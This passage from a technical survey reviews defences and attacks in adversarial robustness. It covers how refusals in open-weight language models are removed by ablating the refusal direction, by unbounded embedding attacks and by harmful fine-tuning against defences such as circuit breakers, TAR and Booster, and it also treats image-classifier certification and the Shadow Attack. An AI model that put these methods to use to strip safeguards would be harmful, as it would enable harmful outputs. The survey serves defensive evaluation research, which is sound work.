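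They presented these results in August 2024, two months before DUCAT appeared. Their third test needed no new loss. It ran AutoAttack on the K scores that the defence actually uses, so moving an image into its own dummy class no longer counted as a success. Yu and colleagues do not report this test for DUCAT, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 29.52% required their weighted loss and how much AutoAttack would have found by attacking the whole defence.

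## Language models trained against limited internal changes

Adversarial training for images relies on small changes to pixel values. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Several defences for language models therefore train against changes to the model's internal values, meaning its weights and the activations it computes while processing text. These defences usually aim to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Prompts alone can defeat many safeguards, and did so most of the time in Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve defences. With an open-weight model, whose weights are public, an attacker can also change the weights and activations directly, by any amount.

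### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat a network as two parts in sequence. The first part, f, turns the input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs x, while latent adversarial training perturbs the activations:

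min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ₚ ≤ ε of L( g( f(x_i) + δ_i ), y_i )

The inner attack is PGD, as for images. It works on text because activations, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts.

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers had not foreseen, such as new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). They reasoned that activations represent concepts more compactly than inputs do, so an attack on the activations might cause a failure even when nobody knows which input would cause it. They perturb the activations only to train the model, and they state that their threat model excludes attackers with access to the activations.

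A norm limit is harder to interpret for activations than for pixels, because all pixels share one scale, while a change of 0.1 may be large for one unit in the network and trivial for another. Casper and colleagues also tried a distance measure that adjusts for each unit's usual range, and found no clear difference in the results. Some perturbed activations may also be ones that no real input could produce.

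The ImageNet comparison used the area under the curve that relates clean accuracy to accuracy under attack. Against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. With some settings, either method could make a language model more responsive to a trojan's trigger.

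Researchers still use and develop latent adversarial training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes it in a comparison on a small language model. One kind of jailbreak succeeded 47.0% of the time after latent adversarial training, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training. For two other kinds, the rates were 6.5% compared with 12.0%, and 55.0% compared with 95.5%. The method therefore helped against jailbreaks, the threat it was meant for, though unevenly. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a version that needs less computation, so far tested only on classifiers built from language models.

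### Refusal concentrated in two components

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in the models' activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If an attacker removes the part of the activations along this direction, the model answers many requests it would otherwise refuse.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues examined how latent adversarial training affects this direction. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model Meta released in 2023. The first had only its original safety training. The second had additional adversarial training with ℓ2-limited changes to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. The third had latent adversarial training with ℓ2-limited changes at the fourth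 layer.

They took the differences between activations for harmful and harmless requests and split them into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variance each explains (a singular value decomposition). They then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused:

| Training | First component | Second component | Still refused (95% interval) |
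|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) |
| Plus embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% (33.9–42.3) |
| Plus latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) |

Latent adversarial training concentrated about 74% of the variance in two components, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. They conclude that the training made the model more vulnerable to an attack based on its own refusal direction. The model was clearly more vulnerable than one given embedding-space training, but it differed from the original model on only 18 requests out of 520 and the intervals overlap, so that difference could be due to chance.

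The refusal direction from the latent-trained model was also the most effective one to remove from the other two models. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the training produced a more precise representation of refusal, which gives an attacker a better target. This is plausible, but the unusually large second component does not by itself explain the result, because removing one direction cannot remove two components.

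The norm limit alone can't have caused the concentration, because both kinds of adversarial training used an ℓ2 limit and only one of them concentrated refusal. The layer where the perturbation is applied may matter more, but Abbas and colleagues tested only one layer, one model and one type of attack. The training objective neither rewards nor penalises the concentration, which is a by-product of training, like an optimiser's implicit bias.

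The attack also falls outside the threat model that Casper and colleagues stated. However, anyone who offers latent adversarial training as protection for open-weight models has to account for attackers who can change the activations. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports 4,862 successful attacks of a similar kind on eight models and proposes adversarially training individual layers as a remedy.

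### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change a model's activations on harmful text so that it can't continue writing it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from a copy of the model and train it on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. If r(x) are the original model's activations and r′(x) those of the copy, training minimises

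c_s · ReLU( cos( r(x_s), r′(x_s) ) ) + c_r · ‖ r(x_r) − r′(x_r) ‖₂

where x_s is a harmful text and x_r an ordinary one. The first term turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. Suppose the original activations are (3, 4). If the copy gives (6, 8), the direction is the same, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is at its highest. If it gives (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the penalty disappears. It also disappears for (−3, −4), because ReLU replaces the cosine of −1 with zero. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Its weight c_r grows from zero during training, while c_s falls by half.

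The training objective includes no attack and no norm limit. Zou and colleagues argued that this was an advantage because the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that elicits it, so disrupting them should stop every attack. This holds only if every way of producing a harmful answer involves activations like those that the training texts produce, and an attack might find others that work.

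The circuit-breaker tests covered ten conditions, one of them without an attack. Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, both small open-weight models, with almost no loss of general ability. A version of Mistral trained adversarially against one gradient-based prompt attack resisted that attack slightly better (7.8% success, against 11.2% with circuit breakers), but the average success rate against it was 31.7%.

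One of the attacks adjusted the input embeddings directly, without having to correspond to real text and without a size limit. It succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious, because an attack without a size limit ought to succeed every time. (Athalye and colleagues had listed the failure of such attacks as a sign of gradient masking.) They changed the optimiser, the starting point and the number of answers checked for each request:

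| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also checking several answers per request | 100% | 100% |

They did no further tuning. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so it failed partly because that setting was badly chosen. The last row also uses an easier test of success, because only one of several answers has to be harmful. The middle row is therefore the fairer comparison with the original figures, and it already shows that those figures were much too low.

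The same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers. The re-test therefore refutes the claim of robustness to unlimited embedding attacks, but it doesn't show whether circuit breakers make such attacks harder. Judging that requires knowing the size of the embedding changes, as with defensive distillation, but Schwinn and Geisler don't report it.

Schwinn and Geisler also caution that embedding attacks are an unrealistically strong threat model for proprietary systems, whose users can send only text, and are mostly relevant to open-weight models. Zou and colleagues had already called the attack unrealistically strong. The re-test does not overturn their results for ordinary prompts, although Schwinn and Geisler mention that other researchers were already getting past circuit breakers with handwritten prompts.

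### Four objectives for resisting harmful fine-tuning

Someone with access to the weights can quickly remove most models' refusals by fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers, because safety training usually suppresses harmful abilities without deleting them. Since about 2023, researchers have been developing training methods intended to make models resist such fine-tuning.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, reviewed fifteen of these defences. They say an attack succeeds if the fine-tuned weights θ_atk satisfy two conditions:

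L_h(θ_atk) ≤ τ_h and L_c(θ_atk) ≤ τ_c

L_h is low when the model gives harmful answers, L_c is low when it performs well on ordinary tasks, and τ_h and τ_c are thresholds. A model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense fails the second condition. A defender can therefore try to prevent fine-tuning from making the model harmful, or allow that but try to make the same fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability.

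Behind the fifteen defences, Zloczower and colleagues found four types of training objective. In each of them, L_align is an ordinary loss for safe and useful behaviour:

| Type | Objective | Examples | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, VAA | changes within a bounded set Δ |
| Removal of information | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise | the activations that harmful text produces during training |
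| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ are the weights after a simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP | the attacks it simulates, usually short ones |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD | a trained link between harmful and ordinary behaviour |

The robust-region objective is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that the set Δ of perturbations may contain changes to embeddings, activations or weights. In an image attack, the threat model includes a norm limit, so the image is clipped back to the ε-ball after every step. An attacker who has downloaded a model can move its weights outside Δ, so a norm limit on weight changes is only an assumption about how long the attacker will continue. For example, if a defence protects against all weight changes of length up to 0.1 and each attack step moves the weights 0.01 in the same direction, the eleventh step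 leaves the protected region, and the objective places no condition on the model's behaviour there.

The R_purge term in the removal objective penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text. RepNoise, for example, pushes these activations towards random noise. Fine-tuning can rebuild this structure, and the objective no longer applies after the model is released.

Defences that simulate an attack differ in what they require of the attacked weights θ′. TAR simulates many steps of fine-tuning and requires the model to remain safe at points along the way. CTRAP simulates one step and trains the resulting model to break down on ordinary text. Booster also simulates one step, but penalises the resulting drop in the harmful loss. A step of length s lowers that loss by about s‖g‖, where g is the loss gradient, so Booster favours a small gradient at the released weights. A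 small gradient slows the first steps of an attack, but, as with defensive distillation, the attacker's target may still be a short distance away.

SEAM, a coupling defence, trains the model so that its gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that lowers the loss on harmful text then raises the loss on ordinary text. Training establishes this relation near the released weights, and it may not hold once fine-tuning has moved the weights away from them.

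### The 72 attacked runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences: Vaccine, VAA and a sharpness-aware unlearning method from the first type, Booster and CTRAP from the third, and SDD from the fourth. They applied each to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The attack minimised the usual training loss on harmful answers and did not target the weak points of any defence. They varied only its learning rate and how long it continued.

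Harmfulness here is an automatic judge's average score, from 0 to 1, for how useful the answers were to someone making a harmful request. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as in an undefended model.

On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one, so by then the defences made almost no difference. Other combinations had more varied outcomes. These are also for the highest learning rate, and capability is average accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

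| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

CTRAP was supposed to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, but the attacked model kept most of its ability. The Qwen3 model defended with VAA did lose its ability, scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. An attacker would gain little from that model, even though it had become more harmful.

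The only defence that clearly held was VAA on Zephyr, where the model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model was much less capable than the undefended Zephyr before any attack (0.425 against 0.664), which may itself limit how useful its harmful answers are. Zloczower and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the defence would survive a longer attack. VAA did not hold in the same way on Qwen3, so its success may depend on the model.

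The experiment has other limits. Each run used one random seed, and all runs used the same harmful data. The unlearning method was designed for a different task and adapted to this one. Zloczower and colleagues also used their capability questions to choose the settings of four of the defences, which probably makes those defences look slightly better than they are. Still, an ordinary attack weakened them, and an attack designed for a particular defence could do more damage.

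### Small changes to the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) makes one of the strongest claims in this field, that TAR is the first method to prove robust under the rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break it) that the paper considers. Soon afterwards, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. As Zloczower and colleagues summarise the result, a safeguard that survives one fine-tuning set-up may fail after small changes to the data or their order, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the prompt format. An attacker might make such changes by accident. A defence that fails under them is fitted to one version of the attack, much as early logit-pairing models were fitted to a short PGD run.

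*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers on tamper-resistant defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research priorities, notes that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

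*TamperBench* attempts to provide a common test, comparable to AutoAttack for images. It runs nine attacks on a model, searches over the settings of each, and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and TAR. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. Fine-tuning attacks generally did the most damage. The embedding attack, which had broken circuit breakers completely in Schwinn and Geisler's test, raised harmfulness comparatively little on models of this size.

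TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Of this drop, 0.08 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A defence that removes so much ability would be hard to justify even if it made the model much safer.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 0.1, yet attackers could still make these models harmful.

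The defences did better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues shortened the attack and used mostly harmless data, a tuned version of Booster reduced one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced another's only to 0.41. After the full attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and TAR that they tuned this way. Booster thus offers real protection against attacks about as weak as those it was designed for, but loses most of it when the attacker trains harder.

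Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. TAR and SEAM were designed to resist fine-tuning attacks, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested them with attacks that remove the refusal direction or influence how the answer begins. These attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On one set of harmful requests, removing the refusal direction raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM, from 5% to 26% for TAR and from 13% to 85% for the undefended model. TAR therefore helped considerably in this test, and SEAM only a little. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of many variants of the attack worked, which favours the attacker, although much smaller searches recovered most of the effect. They propose an extra training term that accounts for the removal of the refusal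 direction, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

### Longer simulated attacks

If defences fail because they train against attacks that are too short, an obvious response is to simulate longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* does this with a method called PATCHER, which abandons the bounded set Δ. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model on safe answers with the loss

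α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

so that the model should remain safe both as released and after the recorded change. Simulating a fresh attack before every training step would cost too much, so PATCHER uses the same δ for many steps and then computes a new one.

The paper supports this with a bound on how far the gradient used in training can differ from the ideal gradient, which would account for the real attack exactly. If the simulated attack takes T_train steps and the real one takes T_test, then for a small learning rate η the relative error is at most about

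η · ( M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train) )

M₋ and M₊ describe how quickly the gradients of the attack loss and the safe loss change as the weights move, and G limits the ratio of the two gradients' sizes. A longer simulated attack makes the second term smaller. The first term remains even when the simulated and real attacks are equally long, and it grows with T_test, which the attacker chooses after release. The result assumes that both attacks use the same data.

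The experiments suggest that this last assumption matters a great deal. The table shows what percentage of one benchmark's harmful requests a small model answered after fine-tuning. Only the first column uses attack data from the same collection as PATCHER's simulated attacks.

| Training before the attack | Same collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
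| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER cut the attack's success by two thirds in the first column and by less than a tenth in the last. On two other benchmarks, its advantage against the third collection was somewhat larger. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Increasing the number of simulated steps sixfold helped a lot, but further increases helped little, perhaps because a long attack on one dataset follows a different path from a long attack on another.

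Vaccine and TAR did worse in this comparison than ordinary safety training alone, much as the image defences made adversarially trained networks less robust. But the developers of a competing method ran the comparison, and other versions of Vaccine and TAR might do better. PATCHER's developers also produced its figures themselves, but they tested it across different datasets, model sizes and attack lengths, which is a broader test than many earlier defences received.

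### Removing the knowledge instead

A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as did methods applied after training.

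*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that this shows resistance to tampering. Two models can give identical outputs while their weights respond differently to training. Suppose a model has a single effective weight w, stored as w = 0.01u. The outputs stay the same, but the gradient with respect to u is a hundred times smaller, and each change in u moves w by only a hundredth as much. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate therefore moves w 10,000 times more slowly. The model seems to resist fine-tuning, but an attacker can restore the original speed by raising the learning rate. Multiplying a classifier's logits by a constant hides adversarial examples in a similar way.

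The paper reports that changing how an unfiltered model stores its weights can reproduce, with little compute, the apparent resistance of the filtered one. It concludes that, after accounting for this, filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. That conclusion concerns how quickly a model can relearn something, so a filtered model may still contain less knowledge at release, and an attacker would still need suitable data to train it.

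*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026's judgement that tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far been hard to make robust. Developers rarely publish tests of how well their own models resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

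## Defences that have held: adversarial training and certificates

Most of the defences described so far lost most of their reported robustness to a better attack. Adversarial training with a strong inner attack has typically lost only a few percentage points. Correct certificates have lost nothing, because they are proved rather than inferred from failed attacks. Both methods protect only inside a norm ball, reduce accuracy and require more computation.

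### One network under repeated attack

Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". They trained another network the same way and invited anyone to attack it.

In that contest, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *cifar10 challenge*, describe, the weights were secret at first. The best attack listed from that stage reused adversarial examples made on a similar public network and left 63.39% accuracy. In December 2017 the team released the weights, and white-box attacks went further:

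| Date | Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | One step (FGSM) | 55.55 |
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04 |
| August 2018 | The same, from 10 random starts | 45.21 |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71 |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04 |

The last row comes from Croce and Hein, who seem to have tested the same network, since they give its reported accuracy as 47.04%. In total, accuracy fell three points from the 20-step result. In April 2026, the RobustBench ranking still listed 44.04% as the best known result for this model.

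Other adversarially trained networks fared similarly. In Croce and Hein's re-test, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 each lost at most 4.58 percentage points of robust accuracy. In the same re-test, robust accuracy fell from 32.32% to 0.28% for a defence that restricts a network's hidden features, and from 64.25% to zero for an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues.

The individual attacks also give little sign of gradient masking on the CIFAR-10 network. The gradient-free Square Attack left 53.10% accuracy, while the three gradient-based attacks left between 44.28% and 44.75%. The evidence is less clear for Mądry's MNIST network, where Square Attack left accuracy about two points lower than the best gradient-based attack did, as one would expect from the pixel thresholds that Tramèr and Boneh found in the network's first layer. Even so, the full AutoAttack lowered its accuracy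 only from 89.62% to 88.50%.

More recent attacks have improved little on AutoAttack under ℓ∞. With 12,000 queries per image, the attack ensembles of Scionis and colleagues were on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack on the 13 models held out for testing. Across all 30 models, their largest improvement on AutoAttack was half a point, or five images out of a thousand. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so this is evidence that the gradient search is close to exhausted, but it is little evidence about gradient masking.

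### Why the figure held

Adversarial training minimises the same loss that test attacks later maximise. A network can therefore do well in training only if it withstands the attack used there or causes that attack to miss harmful inputs that exist. Mądry and colleagues tried to prevent the second outcome by training with a strong attack.

A result called Danskin's theorem explains why the strength of the inner attack matters so much. Write the worst-case loss on one image as

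φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Changing the weights θ also changes which δ is worst, so it isn't obvious how to compute the gradient of φ. The theorem states that, for a smooth loss with a single worst perturbation δ*, one can ignore this shift:

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Danskin's theorem allows a training step to treat the perturbed image as fixed, provided that the perturbation is the one that raises the loss most. If the inner attack finds a milder perturbation, the step lowers the loss at that point but may leave the true worst case unchanged. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions don't hold exactly, because their networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. As evidence that the method still works, they report that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

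For CIFAR-10, the training attack took seven steps of 2/255, starting from a random point in the ball. Seven steps can change a pixel by up to 14/255, nearly the ball's full width of 16/255. The attack ran from only one starting point per training step, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

The network also has to be large enough. A boundary that keeps the entire ball around each training image on the correct side is more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. Making the networks larger lowered the worst-case loss.

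### When one step is not enough

PGD makes training slow, so researchers have often tried to replace it with a single FGSM step. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on clean images too. The method worked better with a smaller ε, because the loss inside the ε-ball was often close to linear, so a single step landed near the worst point.

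Suppose an attacker may raise one pixel value by up to 8/255. The loss is 0.4 on the clean image, and 1.1, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.3 after increases of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The gradient at the clean image points upwards, so FGSM jumps to 8/255, where the loss is lower than on the clean image. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak of 2.3 on its second step. A network with this loss surface looks robust to FGSM, and training on FGSM examples does not penalise the peak.

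Testing a defence only with a one-step attack can hide its failure. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured only with FGSM, a one-step attack. At any ε above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training and found that it could nearly match PGD training if the step started from a random point in the ball. They gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden failure in which accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within about one pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. To deal with it, they chose the step size carefully, measured accuracy under PGD during training and stopped when it collapsed.

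Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start does not prevent the collapse at larger limits. Their repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) )

where η is a random point in the ball. If the loss is linear there, the two gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. In the one-pixel example, the gradient reverses after the peak, so for an η beyond it the cosine is −1 and the penalty reaches its maximum of 2λ. GradAlign thus makes the single step a better guide to the worst case, at the price of some extra gradient computation.

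Both repaired versions have remained robust under re-testing. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 43.21% for the network from *Fast is better than free* and 43.93% for the one with GradAlign, close to the 44.04% of Mądry's larger network. Their clean accuracy is lower than that network's, at 83.34% and 79.84%.

### The best robust accuracy so far

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still topped the CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, a gap of 20 points. The ranking contained no model from 2025 or 2026, though somebody may have claimed a higher figure elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy RobustBench lists is 42.66%, from a network with 75.22% clean accuracy, a gap of nearly 33 points.

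Much of the progress since 2017 has come from more and better training data. RobustBench includes several networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, trained with different numbers of synthetic images:

| Year | Synthetic images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25 | 70.69 |

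Other details of training changed too, so the data may not explain the whole increase. But clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, which suggests that a shortage of data caused part of the usual trade-off between them.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how much adversarial training can improve robustness by fitting curves that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. According to these curves, earlier leading models had divided their computation badly. With a better division, the team beat the previous record using 20% less computation for training and 70% less for running the network. But the curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and they approach that level so slowly that the team considered large further gains from scale impractical.

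People's estimated accuracy on the same attacked images is also about 90%, since some of those images no longer show their original class. This agreement with the curves' prediction is suggestive, but the curves extrapolate from 74% to 90%, and a new training method could follow a different curve.

Attempts to add something on top of an adversarially trained network have a worse record. MeanSparse inserts an operation that removes small variations in a network's features. Another defence adds a neural differential equation, a layer that computes its output by following an equation over time. This table compares each with the network it was built on, in per cent:

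| Addition | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural differential equation, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All four additions appear to help under AutoAttack but leave the network slightly less robust against adapted attacks. For MeanSparse, the adapted attack used BPDA to get gradients through the new operation. For the neural differential equation, adding adversarial examples made on the original network was enough. Nearly all the remaining robustness came from the underlying adversarially trained network.

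### Certificates

Interval arithmetic is one way to prove that no permitted change to an input alters a network's prediction. If one input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the input.

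The ranges are usually too wide because they ignore how the values change together, so certified training shapes the network to keep them narrow. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained this way, with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3. In its original evaluation, the network's accuracy under attack was 96.38%. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, a range of 64 images in 10,000. Of the MNIST networks they tested, this one resisted AutoAttack best.

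A later attack could narrow this range, but it can't push accuracy below the proven bound unless the proof or the program that implements it contains a mistake. (Rounding errors can be such a mistake, since proofs often assume exact arithmetic.)

Certification reduces accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists a network from the same work with 32.24% proven accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% under AutoAttack. The two figures are close, but clean accuracy is only 44.73%, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary network in the ranking. In attacks so far, Mądry's network has also been more robust than the certified one.

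### Randomised smoothing

Interval methods are hard to scale to large networks. Randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter formulated it in 2019, works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label, which is the prediction the certificate covers.

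Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, one can use the simpler, more conservative formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels at least 90% of noisy copies "cat", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R = 0.64.

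The formula follows from asking how quickly a shift of the image could reduce the share of "cat" answers. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" for 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses this share fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share after the move is

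Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

A move of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Any other classifier, including a deep network with masked gradients, keeps at least as large a share. A better attack doesn't change this limit, because it does not depend on how the attacker searches.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower bound from a sample. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The sample size also limits the radius. At that level of confidence, if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the bound on p_A is 0.9931 and the radius is at most 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies the radius is at most 3.81σ, so a hundred times as much computation increases the maximum radius by about half.

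More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, with noise of σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images correctly at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and accuracy without an attack was 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, but accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

These radii are small for changes spread over the whole picture. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values, so a change of ℓ2 length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step. The certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to give the same label to more than 99.97% of the noisy copies to reach that radius.

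### The Shadow Attack

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. In 2020 Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein used this to attack certified classifiers without contradicting any proof. Their Shadow Attack drops the norm limit and looks for a large change that people are unlikely to notice. For a wrong class t, it minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ₁ · TV(δ) + λ₂ · C(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ)

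TV, the total variation, measures how much δ differs between neighbouring pixels, so a low value means a smooth change. C measures the overall shift in colour. D measures the difference between the changes to red, green and blue, and keeping it low makes the image lighter or darker without tinting it. The resulting change looks like a soft shadow across the picture. The ℓ2 length of δ can be far above the certified radius, because many small changes in the same direction add up.

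Against randomised smoothing, the attack averages the loss over many noisy copies of the altered image, to search for an image that the classifier consistently mislabels under noise. The certified radius increases with this consistency, and the altered images often received radii as large as those of natural images.

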